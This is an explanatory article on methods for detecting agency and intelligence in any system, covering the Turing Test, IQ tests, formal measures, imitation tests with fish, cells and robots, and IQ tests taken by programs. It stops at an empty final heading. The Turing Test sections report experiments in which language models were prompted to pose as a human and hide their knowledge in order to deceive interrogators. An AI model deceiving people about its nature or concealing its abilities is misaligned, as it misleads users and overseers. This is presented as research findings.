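# Detecting agency and intelligence in any system: methods beyond the Turing Test and IQ

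## What a test for any system would have to do

Detecting agency and intelligence means establishing, by observation or experiment, whether a system pursues goals and how well it achieves them. Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward goals, and intelligence is how well it achieves goals across many different situations. The system may be a person, a crow, a single cell, a computer program, a robot or an ant colony. Psychologists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all worked on parts of the problem, but Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is still no established method for attributing goals reliably.

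The two best-known tests, the Turing Test and the IQ test, use human performance as their standard. That standard may not be useful for an unfamiliar system, which may not speak, may not want anything that people want, and may react within a millisecond or over several weeks. A test for any system would have to show whether it pursues goals, and how well, despite these differences.

### Two tests with a human yardstick

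Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, based his test on a guessing game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, the woman tries to help, and both type their replies so that their voices don't identify them. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In the version that became standard, a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and must say which is the human. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Language models have since done better than that, with interrogators taking GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time in trials that Wong (2025) reports in *Interrogating artificial agency*.

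Turing raised the most important difficulty here, that a machine might think in a way very different from a man and so fail his test. A man pretending to be a machine would also fail at once, because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", and his only reply was that it doesn't matter for a machine that plays the imitation game well. That answers the objection just for systems that pass, and an octopus or a bacterium is certain to fail, whatever it can do.

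IQ tests, by contrast, compare a person with other people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, trace them to the French psychologist Alfred Binet, who in 1905 gave children 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, and compared each child with others of the same age. The original intelligence quotient was the child's mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern testers instead fit the scores of a norm group to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, commonly in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, a score of 115 is higher than about 84% of the norm group's scores. A score has no meaning without the norm group, and Legg and Hutter doubt that a group of machines could serve this purpose, because some machines may outperform others by orders of magnitude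 and the whole distribution shifts with technology.

A person's rank on such puzzles can tell us about more than puzzles because human abilities are correlated. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on all the others, a pattern the psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes John Carroll's reanalysis of more than 400 studies, every one of which contained a general component that accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance. Psychologists call this component the general factor, or *g*. Test scores at about age 11 also correlate with national examination results at 16, in some studies as highly as 0.8. Nobody knows what produces *g*. Most models treat it as a cause of test performance, but *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that one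 can also specify it as a consequence.

On either reading, *g* describes how people differ from one another. Memory for digits correlates with reasoning in people, so a person's memory for digits is some evidence of how well they reason. A telephone stores digits perfectly, but we can't infer anything about its reasoning from that. To apply an IQ score to another kind of subject, a tester would have to show that the same correlations hold among subjects of that kind.

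Both tests also rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook. The subject of a Turing Test must use language. Some IQ tests use problems without words. In Raven's progressive matrices, for example, the subject picks the shape that best continues a pattern, but still has to understand that this is the task. In both tests, the tester assumes that the subject is willing to try.

### Agency, intelligence and consciousness

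A novice at chess may want to win as much as a grandmaster does, so a record of lost games does not show that the novice was pursuing something else. Arghal and colleagues argue that a machine's consistent failure may likewise reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal. A test of agency therefore needs some way to separate trying from succeeding, which a test score alone does not provide.

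Consciousness is a separate question that neither the Turing Test nor IQ tests address. In 1949, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine should be called the equal of a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine, and that by the same standard none of us could be sure other people think. He agreed that consciousness is mysterious but did not think the mystery had to be solved before his own question could be answered.

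The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a similar line about goals. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of nature to trace the effects of the input through the circuitry, which would work in principle but would be hopelessly laborious. From the design stance, one relies on knowledge of the program and assumes that each part does its job. The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That left the intentional stance, in which one treats the computer as a rational holder of beliefs and desires, ascribes to it information about the board and the goal of checkmate, and works out the most reasonable move. This strategy does not depend on what the computer is made of or whether it is conscious.

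It also does not depend on the system resembling a human. Dennett imagined a distant planet whose inhabitants multiply, decay and react to events but can otherwise differ from people in any way. If natural selection has shaped them, an observer can identify the dangers and benefits in their surroundings, estimate which goals would help them survive and reproduce, and use those goals to predict their behaviour. Dennett acknowledged that this reasoning is circular, because the observer must assume desires to infer beliefs from behaviour, and assume beliefs to infer desires. The needs of survival and the assumption of good design constrain these inferences, but for a program of unknown purpose, the constraint from survival needs is missing.

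The stance is a strategy for predicting a system, so a test must also compare its predictions with those of a direct rule from inputs to outputs that doesn't mention goals. A system best described by such a rule is called a device. A simple thermostat is the usual hard case. One can predict its behavior by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees, but the rule "close the circuit below 20 degrees" predicts it just as well. Researchers disagree about whether any such comparison establishes a fact about the system; *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that it shows only how well an observer's model fits.

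### The formal vocabulary

Researchers use a few formal concepts to turn such comparisons into numbers. One toy case can illustrate all of them. A speck moves along a narrow channel of water, one step left or right at a time, and a lamp shines at the right-hand end.

The speck's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses actions given what it has observed. For example, it might step toward the lamp with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. A utility function represents a goal by assigning a number to each outcome, such as 1 for reaching the lamp and 0 for ending anywhere else. Goal-directedness is the degree to which behaviour is well predicted by assuming that it serves some utility function. It is often unclear which utility function that is. For example, exactly the same steps would serve a utility function that assigns 1 to reaching the right-hand end of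 the channel, whether or not the lamp is there.

Now take two hypotheses. Either the speck seeks the lamp with the policy just given, or it wanders, and each direction has probability 0.5. An observer records ten steps, eight of them toward the lamp. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses gave to that observation:

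(0.9⁸ × 0.1²) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 4.4

The record is thus 4.4 times as likely if the speck seeks the lamp as if it wanders. If an observer initially thought wandering ten times as likely as seeking, the record raises the odds of seeking to 0.44 to 1, a probability of about 31%. The observer should therefore still think wandering more likely, though by less than before.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the options, where *p* is each option's probability, and its unit is the bit. The wanderer has an entropy of 1 bit per step, the lamp-seeker about 0.47, and a speck that always steps right has 0. Low entropy does not prove that a system has a goal, because a stone rolling downhill is also highly predictable.

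The Kolmogorov complexity of a single object, such as the written record of the speck's steps, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A thousand steps to the right have a very short program (print "R" a thousand times), whereas a thousand steps chosen by coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than the record itself. The length depends on the reference machine, which is the universal computer or programming language used, because a language with a one-letter command for a particular jumble of steps would make that jumble look simple. Switching reference machines changes the complexity of any object by at most a constant, roughly the size of a translator from one language to the other. That constant hardly matters for a very long record but can badly distort the result for a short one. No program computes Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so practical tests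 have to approximate it.

A test should not treat more complexity as more intelligence. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, discuss a signal arriving from space. Very low complexity suggests a regular source such as a pulsar, and very high complexity suggests random noise. A message should fall between the two, with later parts that build on earlier ones.

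### What a general method needs

Anyone who wants to test the speck, or anything else, must first draw a boundary around it. This is difficult because a system's abilities can depend on what the boundary includes. An ant colony may manage what no single ant can, and a person's ability to calculate changes when they have pen and paper. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warn that a tester may recognise every individual in a swarm and still miss an intelligence that belongs only to the collective.

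A test also needs an interface, the channel through which the subject receives the task and responds. A universal test is meant for any kind of subject, at any speed, with all scores on one scale. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say that its task must stay exactly the same while the tester fits the interface to each subject, and that a fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides any. A poor interface can hide a subject's abilities. People around Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, believed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. Timing can mislead testers in the same way, because subjects differ in speed. The chimpanzee Ayumu can note the positions of nine numerals shown for 60 milliseconds, too briefly for many people to place even one, while plants respond far more slowly than animals do.

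Dowe and Hernández-Orallo express the consequence in a formula:

U(π, M, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of [ lim as τ → ∞ of Υ(π, M, θ, τ) ]

Here π is the subject, M a class of tasks, θ one setting of speed and resolution from the set Θ of possible settings, τ the testing time, and Υ the score on an ordinary test. The universal score U is the subject's best score under any setting. Since no tester can try every setting, the procedure tends to underestimate U. A very long search could instead overestimate it, because the tester may train the subject in the process.

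The subject also needs a reason to perform. Nobody can explain the aim of an experiment to a rat, so the experimenter rewards selected behaviours, usually with food. Legg and Hutter point out that this confounds working out the task with solving it, so a low score may reflect a failure at either. To choose a reward, the tester must also know what the subject wants. A tester who does not know can only infer a goal from the subject's habits and from what it resists. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo grade the difficulty of testing by how much the tester knows beforehand. In the easiest case, the tester knows the agent, its rewards, the medium of communication and the right speed and resolution. In the hardest, the tester has not yet recognised that there is an agent.

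Finally, a test has to show that agency explains the system's behaviour better than a null model, which describes chance or goalless behaviour. This comparison is needed because human observers are poor judges of agency. Wong recalls a classic demonstration in which people attributed agency to flat, moving geometric figures. The choice of null model matters as much as having one. Eight steps out of ten toward the lamp are evidence of seeking if the alternative is that the speck wanders at random, but not if the alternative is that it drifts to the right with probability 0.9, because drifting and seeking give the record exactly the same probability.

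### Watching, intervening and looking inside

Moving the lamp to the left-hand end will separate the seeker from the drifter, which further watching can't do while the lamp stays where it is. The seeker should now step toward the lamp nine times in ten, and the drifter, which keeps its old direction, only one time in ten. Each step toward the lamp therefore multiplies the odds in favour of seeking by nine, and three such steps multiply them by 729. A device wired to move toward light would also pass this test, so the experimenter might next put a barrier in the way to see whether the speck goes round it. Opening the speck up would provide a different kind of evidence, by showing whether anything inside it keeps track of where the lamp is.

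Arghal and colleagues used all three kinds of evidence to study a small OpenAI language model that had to move through grid mazes to a goal square. They first observed its behavior, comparing each move with the best available one on grids of 7 to 15 cells a side with varying amounts of wall. The share of optimal moves fell as the grids became larger and more obstructed. On its own, this could mean either that the model pursued the goal less strongly or that the problem was harder.

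The researchers therefore altered the mazes. They mirrored or rotated the grid, or swapped its start and goal, which leaves the difficulty unchanged. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance, which is evidence against the idea that the model had merely learned particular layouts. They learned more by leaving a key in the maze but removing the door it would have opened. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. An observer who knew only the official goal would have dismissed these moves as noise.

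The researchers trained probes, small models trained to extract a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with it. A move that is wrong on the true grid can therefore be reasonable on the agent's map, which can't be seen from the agent's behavior alone.

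Relying on internal evidence introduces its own bias. Wong observes that theories which tie agency to a particular architecture usually start from humans or from animals with nervous systems, and so risk excluding systems built differently. Behavioural criteria avoid that restriction but make it easy to attribute agency to systems that lack it, and Wong concludes that neither approach is sufficient alone. Internal evidence is also hard to gather from a cell or a colony, because a researcher looking for an internal map must first know which of the system's many changing quantities might carry one.

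## Imitation tests with cells, fish and machines

The Turing Test can work without a human or a conversation. It needs a reference system that is an accepted example of the thing in question, a candidate to compare with it, a channel that carries some of their behaviour, and a judge that must tell them apart. In Turing's version, these are a person, a computer, typed messages and an interrogator. Researchers have since used fish, living cells and robots as the reference, and bacteria and computer programs as judges.

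### What a judge's accuracy measures

Suppose the judge receives one record of behaviour, which is equally likely to come from the reference or the candidate. Let P(x) be the probability that the reference produces the record x, and Q(x) the probability that the candidate does. Whatever the judge's reasoning, it amounts to choosing a set A of records to attribute to the reference. The judge is right if the reference produces a record in A or the candidate produces one outside it:

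accuracy = ½ P(A) + ½ [1 − Q(A)] = ½ + ½ [P(A) − Q(A)]

To make this as large as possible, A should contain exactly the records that the reference is more likely to produce than the candidate is. P(A) − Q(A) is then the total variation distance between the two distributions, TV(P, Q), which also equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all records. It is 0 if the two systems behave identically and 1 if they never produce the same record. The best possible judge is therefore right with probability

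½ + ½ TV(P, Q)

In the earlier example of the speck in its channel of water, let the reference be the lamp-seeker, which steps toward the lamp with probability 0.9, and the candidate the wanderer, which does so with probability 0.5. If the judge sees a single step, the distance is ½ (|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = 0.4, and the best judge is right 70% of the time. If the judge sees ten steps, the best rule is to answer "seeker" when at least eight of them go toward the lamp. That happens in 93.0% of the seeker's records and 5.5% of the wanderer's, so the distance is about 0.875 and the best judge is right about 94% of the time. A longer test can therefore make the same two systems much easier to tell apart.

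A real judge doesn't know P and Q and may do much worse than this. An accuracy of 50% can mean that the systems behave alike or that the judge missed the difference. An accuracy well below 50% is evidence of a difference, because reversing all the judge's answers would make them right well over half the time. The formula also covers a judge who sees both systems side by side. The record is then the pair, and the judge has to decide which of the two possible orders it is in.

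### Language models as candidates

In the experiment reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each interrogator talked to only one partner. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. At those rates, if half the partners had been people and half GPT-4, interrogators would have been right 56.5% of the time, a little better than guessing.

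A year later the same researchers ran the three-party version, which they expected to be harder for a machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. Some models had only a minimal prompt, with instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human and background information such as recent news. Others also had to adopt the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

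| Machine and prompt | Undergraduates | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% |

ELIZA was there as a check. Had interrogators simply been guessing, they would have picked it half the time as well.

Across both groups, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 185 of 254 games, or 73%. If the model were indistinguishable from a human, as people often conclude from such a result, they would have picked it in about 127. Reversing every verdict would have identified the human 73% of the time, so the messages did contain a difference between the model and the people, but interrogators tended to draw the wrong conclusion from it. LLaMa with the persona was closer to chance at 56% overall,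 but that figure averages 45% in one group and 65% in the other.

Whether GPT-4.5 passed depends on what the test is meant to measure. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's criterion was that the machine should do as well as the man in the original game, and that his 70% figure was a prediction. This criterion measures successful deception, and a machine can meet it while behaving quite differently from the people it imitates.

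Later runs show that the result depends heavily on whether the test uses text or speech. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that the Finnish language and culture would make imitation harder, but in 36 games the judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model met the preset criterion for passing, although with so few games the result is also compatible with judges who are right about two-thirds of the time. Speech was much harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged human English speakers to be human 86.7% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the best of eleven speech systems. The systems included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones may do better.

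In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations for a judge's failure. They collected answers that people and GPT models had given to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, and kept only the correct ones. Each of 3,824 people then judged one pair of answers, one from a human and one from a machine. The researchers measured performance with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as judges get better at telling the two sources apart. For GPT-4's answers, d′ was 1.36 when people were asked to find the machine's answer and 1.10 when they were asked to find the human's. For GPT-5's answers, these scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27.

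A simple statistical classifier did far better on the same texts. Using 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, it reached an accuracy of 98.3% for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. By the formula above, 92.5% implies a distance of at least 0.85 between the two possible orders of a pair. GPT-5 also performed well as a judge, with a d′ of about 2. Human judges still relied on length, which had distinguished GPT-4's answers from people's but no longer distinguished GPT-5's. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake as a judge, tending to choose the longer answer as the human's, and so did worse than chance. The models were not instructed to write like a person, so a persona might have removed some of these clues. Even so, the experiment shows that people can perform close to chance even when the texts clearly differ.

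### Shoals and crowds

The same pattern appears when the reference is not human. In *A Turing test for collective motion*, Herbert-Read, Romenskyy and Sumpter (2015) filmed Pacific blue-eyes, a small fish, in a circular tank and built a computer model of their movements. The model matched the real shoals on two standard statistics, how closely the fish align with one another and how far each is from its nearest neighbour. The researchers then put a game online that showed players six pairs of videos, each with ten moving dots. In each pair, the dots in one video followed the tracks of real fish and those in the other followed the model, and players had to choose the real fish.

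If players couldn't tell the difference, about 28 of the 1,775 would get all six right and about 28 would get all six wrong, or one in 64 each. Both scores were significantly more common than that. Many players could evidently see a consistent difference but did not know which kind of movement was real. Eighteen specialists in collective motion could tell which was real on their first attempt. The 119 members of the public who played more than once improved on their second game. Players with perfect scores mentioned the spacing of the group and the smoothness of the paths, which the two statistics had not captured.

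Webster and Amos (2020), in *A Turing test for crowds*, found the same thing with human crowds. Students who saw real and simulated crowds side by side could reliably tell them apart, but could not say which were real, because they had an idealised picture of how crowds move. A test that records only the share of correct answers can therefore come out near 50% even when nearly every judge sees the difference. Measuring how consistently each judge answers, as the fish experiment did, avoids this problem.

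One way to remove people's preconceptions is to let the reference species judge. In *Simulating individual movement in fish*, researchers gave 32 live sticklebacks a choice between two animated sticklebacks, one following a path recorded from a real fish and the other a simulated path with the same movement statistics. A preference would show that the fish can tell the two apart, but a lack of preference is harder to interpret, since a fish may notice a difference and not care about it. *Closed-loop real-virtual interactions validate 3D model of social coordination in fish* describes a two-way interaction, in which a model controls a virtual fish in real time as it is projected onto the inside of a bowl.

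### A living cell as the interrogator

Biologists trying to build artificial cells face a problem much like Turing's, because they have no agreed definition of life to judge success by. In *The imitation game*, Cronin, Krasnogor and colleagues (2006) proposed a thought experiment in which a natural cell interrogates an artificial one, which they called a "chell". The two would communicate by chemical signals or mechanical forces, and the chell would pass if the natural cell responded to it as it would to its own kind. The chell's size and materials would not matter. A chell that passed using simple signalling molecules could then face a harder test, such as one involving gene transfer.

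The first experiment in this direction used one-way communication. *Gene-Expressing Liposomes as Synthetic Cells for Molecular Communication Studies* describes how Gardner and colleagues enclosed a chemical reaction in liposomes, tiny bubbles of fatty membrane. Some of the products leaked out and combined with borate in the surrounding liquid to form a molecule similar to one that the bacterium *Vibrio harveyi* uses as a signal. The bacteria responded by emitting light. In *Two-Way Chemical Communication between Artificial and Natural Cells*, Lentini, Yeh Martín and colleagues (2017) built artificial cells that could both detect bacterial signals and send signals back.

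Lentini and colleagues also scored how closely their artificial cells resembled living ones. *On the "Life-Likeness" of Synthetic Cells* (Damiano and Stano, 2020) explains the calculation. The reference was the gene activity of *Vibrio fischeri* bacteria when they communicate with each other. The activity of 175 genes differed from this reference when the bacteria signalled to artificial cells that could not reply, compared with 107 genes when the artificial cells could reply. The replies therefore removed 68 of the 175 differences, which gives a score of 39%.

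Damiano and Stano object that these artificial cells expressed just two genes, one to detect the signal and one to produce the answer. A simpler cell, supplied with a ready-made detector, would send the same answer and also score 39%, as would a vastly more complex cell that made all its own machinery, which nobody can yet build. Damiano and Stano would instead compare how much of its own organisation each cell produces and maintains, and they suggest that the existing cell might then score below 1%. This comparison requires a theory of what makes something alive, and the main attraction of an imitation test is that it doesn't need one. They reply that it is reasonable to rely on such a theory because biologists understand single cells much better than anyone understands human intelligence. A similar argument would be much harder to make for agency.

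### Turing Learning

In the tests so far, someone had to supply both the imitation and the judge. In *Turing learning*, Li, Gauci and Groß (2016) had a computer evolve both at once. The system to be imitated was a swarm of small wheeled robots, each with a sensor that detects only whether another robot is straight ahead. Four numbers fully describe a robot's policy: the speeds of its left and right wheels when it sees another robot and when it doesn't. The researchers knew these numbers, but the program had to work them out from the robots' movements.

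The procedure starts with two random populations, 100 models and 100 classifiers. A model is a guess at the four numbers. A classifier is a small neural network that receives an individual's speed and rate of turning over ten seconds and labels it genuine or counterfeit. Each generation then goes through the following steps:

1. Each model takes control of a replica robot, which moves among ten genuine robots.
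2. Every classifier labels the movements of the genuine robots and the replicas.
3. Each model receives a fitness equal to the share of classifiers that it fooled.
4. Each classifier receives a fitness of ½ (share of genuine records it recognised + share of counterfeit records it recognised).
5. The fitter half of each population survives and produces mutated offspring.

The classifiers' fitness equals the accuracy of a judge with equal priors. Evolution therefore pushes the classifiers toward the best possible judge and pushes the models to reduce the distance that such a judge could exploit. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues independently used the same idea in generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images.

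After 1,000 generations in simulation, the best models recovered the four numbers with average errors between 0.01 and 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1. Groups of 50 simulated robots running these models also gathered into clusters, with no statistically significant difference from the originals in any of 30 cases. With real robots, ten runs of about five hours each gave median values of −0.65, −0.99, 0.99 and −0.99, close to the true values of −0.7, −1, 1 and −1.

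A more conventional method, which minimises the squared difference between the model's speeds and those of the genuine robots, failed on the same task. The true speed of the left wheel is −0.7 when a robot sees nothing and 1 when it sees another robot, but an outside observer doesn't know what the robot sees. The method therefore inferred a speed of about −0.54 for both situations, close to the average. Since the right wheel always turns at −1, a robot with that policy would move the same way whether or not it saw another robot. Li and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, such an average gives a lower squared error than the true policy.

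Late in a run, when nearly all the models resemble one another, the evolved judges (classifiers) specialise in telling those similar models from the genuine robots. When Li and colleagues tested the fittest classifiers on 14,641 models spanning the whole range of possibilities, their accuracy fluctuated between 62% and 80%, although other classifiers in the same populations exceeded 95%. A candidate that fools the current judges may therefore still be easy for another judge to detect.

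Turing Learning can help detect agency, a use its inventors did not discuss. An observer who watches the robots gather might suppose that each one seeks company. The recovered policy is to reverse in a circle when nothing is in view and to spin on the spot when another robot is. This policy is a device that reproduces the gathering, and its description includes no goal. Gathering was the goal of the engineers, who had searched for the policy that gathered robots fastest. A researcher could evolve the best device that imitates an unknown system and then check whether any classifier can still tell the two apart. If none can, the observed behaviour gives no reason to prefer an explanation in terms of goals. A classifier that succeeds leaves open whether the system is an agent or a more complicated device.

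### Likeness and ability

The obvious objection to all these tests is that they measure how much a candidate resembles the reference. They reject unfamiliar agents, as Turing's own version does, and they pass good mimics even if they lack the ability that made the reference worth imitating.

Jones and Bergen's results support the objection. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their judgements were among the most accurate when they decided a witness was human because it didn't know something. A capable machine therefore does better by hiding what it knows, as the successful persona prompt instructed. The ranking of the machines also didn't follow their abilities. ELIZA, which has almost none, won 23% of its games, and GPT-4o won 21%. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Jones and Bergen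 conclude that the test fundamentally measures humanlikeness.

They still argue that superficial tricks cannot fully explain success in the three-party version, because the machine has to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. But as with the idealised crowds, a machine could win by fitting the interrogator's picture of a person better than real people do. Human judges also make systematic errors about animals, so replacing the human reference would not solve this problem.

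A better defence of the test is mathematical. Total variation distance is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two systems give to any event. If people solve a certain puzzle in 80% of conversations and the distance between people and a machine is 0.05, the machine must solve it in 75% to 85% of conversations. The same limit applies to every other ability that shows up in the channel, so nobody has to define intelligence or decide in advance which abilities matter. An interrogator who can ask anything and follow up on weak answers has a good chance of finding any difference, whereas a fixed list of questions can miss it. If a candidate really is indistinguishable from people, the test therefore supports a strong conclusion about what it can do.

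However, the defence holds only if the distance is small, and a judge's failure to tell the two apart does not show that it is. The defence also covers only behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up a stored reply to every possible conversation, which could match a person's answers without any reasoning. Such a machine could not exist in practice, because even with just 1,000 possible remarks at each of ten turns, its table would need 10³⁰ entries. A real machine that passes a long and varied test must generate its replies in a more compact way, and some researchers have proposed adding compression tasks to the test for this reason. An artificial cell that has to send only one signal does not need to do this, which is why two genes were enough for a score of 39%.

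### The comparison with detecting design

Montañez (2016), in *Detecting Intelligence*, argues that the Turing Test relies on the same assumptions as intelligent design, the theory that organisms show signs of an intelligent designer. Scientists overwhelmingly reject that theory as pseudoscience. Montañez describes the test as a chain, S → W → Ŝ, in which S is the sender, W the words on the screen and Ŝ the judge's guess about the sender. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that the guess cannot contain more information about the sender than the words do. The test therefore presupposes that intelligent and unintelligent causes leave different traces, and that a judge can recognise the difference from the traces alone.

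Montañez then argues that if a machine is probably intelligent when judges repeatedly mistake its products for those of an intelligent cause, the same should be true of nature, in which people have seen design at least since Cicero. He concludes that we must either stop treating the Turing Test as a reliable sign of intelligence or accept that nature probably has an intelligent cause. He answers the objection that evolution explains organisms by arguing that engineers also know exactly how a computer produces its output, so a known mechanism cannot by itself rule out intelligence.

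The dilemma is a problem for anyone who treats a human impression of intelligence as sufficient evidence. It is less of a problem for the test as defined in this section, because passing requires a comparison with a reference. Nobody has compared organisms with the products of a known designer of organisms and found that judges could not tell them apart. A judge also needs some idea of what each source is likely to produce. Researchers can collect examples of conversation from people and from machines, but nobody has examples of universes or species known to come from a designer. A judge who knows about natural selection should expect well-adapted organisms even without a designer, so their adaptation is not in itself evidence for one.

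Montañez also concedes that a mind very unlike ours might escape detection, but he regards this as the right kind of error because a test should avoid attributing intelligence to things that lack it. This preference may be sensible for testing a chatbot built to resemble people. In a search for agency in cells, swarms or unfamiliar machines, it would exclude many of the systems the search is meant to find.

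## Human intelligence tests taken by machines

Unlike imitation tests, which show how closely a machine resembles people, IQ tests give a score for ability. A researcher can type the questions into a computer and mark the answers. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, proposed that experts assemble a new battery of tests to give Watson, IBM's quiz-show program, an actual IQ. He doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that somebody had already given IQ tests to a computer program eight years earlier.

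### A small program with an average IQ

Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, described a program of about 960 lines of Perl code from an undergraduate project. They had noticed that most IQ tests reuse a few types of question. The program first searches a question for keywords. If it finds "which" and "sequence", for example, it treats the question as a series to continue. It then checks whether the numbers form an arithmetic progression, a geometric progression or another common pattern, and calculates the next term. If the question asks which two letters complete "ma", "fa" and "chara", the program searches a word list until it finds an ending that fits all three.

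The program could not answer many other types of question, such as those with pictures, directions or codes. When it could not attempt a question with *n* options, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/*n* of a point, the average result of guessing. They also had to retype most of the questions in a format it could read.

The program averaged 96 on twelve tests, close to the human average of 100. On eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck it scored between 95 and 112.5. On the other four it scored 108, 84, 60 and 59. It did well on tests that emphasised mathematics and patterns, and badly on those that needed general knowledge or an understanding of language.

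Sanghi and Dowe acknowledged that a small change in the wording of a question could make their program fail, and they did not conclude that it was about as intelligent as an average person. Most of the intelligence behind the score belonged to the people who had studied the tests and written the procedures. Similarly, Hernández-Orallo (2016) notes in *AI Evaluation* that one could say Deep Blue's research team defeated Garry Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer.

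An IQ test relies on the assumption that the subject is not just a collection of special-purpose procedures for answering IQ questions. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that this is obviously true of a human, or even an ape, but may be false of a computer. Some researchers hope to solve the problem with more tests. Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski, for example, would call an agent intelligent if and only if it excels at all established, validated tests of human intelligence. Adding tests makes the programmer's job harder, but a larger collection of special-purpose procedures could still pass them all.

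Detterman's experts could also have chosen only questions that the Perl program failed. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare such a test to a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that a website asks visitors to read to prove they are human. The experts would have to replace the questions whenever machines improved, and questions chosen because they separate people from current machines might not measure intelligence.

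### What a number series measures

A person asked to continue the series 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 might notice that the gaps are 2, 4, 8 and 16, infer that the next gap is 32, and answer 65. Psychologists use such questions to measure inductive reasoning, the ability to find a general rule from examples. A test of this kind has construct validity if its scores reflect that ability.

A program can reach 65 with much less. Suppose its programmer has told it to try rules of the form "multiply the last term by *a* and add *b*". The first three terms give two equations:

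3*a* + *b* = 5 and 5*a* + *b* = 9

The solution is *a* = 2 and *b* = −1. The program checks that this rule also produces 17 and 33, then calculates 2 × 33 − 1 = 65. The programmer did the hardest part by deciding what kind of rule to look for. A correct answer is therefore evidence that the program can continue series of this kind, but little evidence about whether it could find a different kind of rule.

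Even for people, some series are poor measures of reasoning. Gizmag gives the example 2, 7, 1, 8, where the next number is 2 because these are the first digits of the constant *e*. Almost no one could answer correctly without already knowing those digits. Testers can leave such questions out of tests for people, but it is much harder to know which questions a language model can answer from memory.

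To compare people and machines on one scale, a test also needs measurement invariance: a score must mean the same thing in both groups. In the Rasch model, a simple model of test answers, the probability that a subject answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the subject's ability and b the question's difficulty. Measurement invariance requires each question to have the same difficulty b in every group.

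Suppose the difficulty b is −2 for the easy series 7, 10, 13, 16 and +2 for the harder series 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, in which each term is the sum of the previous two plus 2. A person who gets the harder question right half the time has an ability θ of 2, and should get the easy one right 98% of the time. The Perl program had procedures for both kinds of series, but it fails the easy question if the tester words it in an unexpected way. Most people would hardly notice the change. No single value of θ can describe a subject that reliably solves the hard question and reliably fails the easy one.

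For a new human population, psychologists could re-estimate the difficulty of each question from that population's answers. Machines have no such norm group, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo add that anyone can write a program that fails the easy questions and answers the difficult ones.

The general factor *g* does not solve the problem either, because the correlations found in people do not carry over to machines. Special-purpose programs can do arithmetic, which has little to do with *g* in people, but completing a series correlates strongly with *g* and was also easy to program. Reading distorted letters was difficult for the machines of 2012, although it takes people almost no thought.

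### IQ scores and training data

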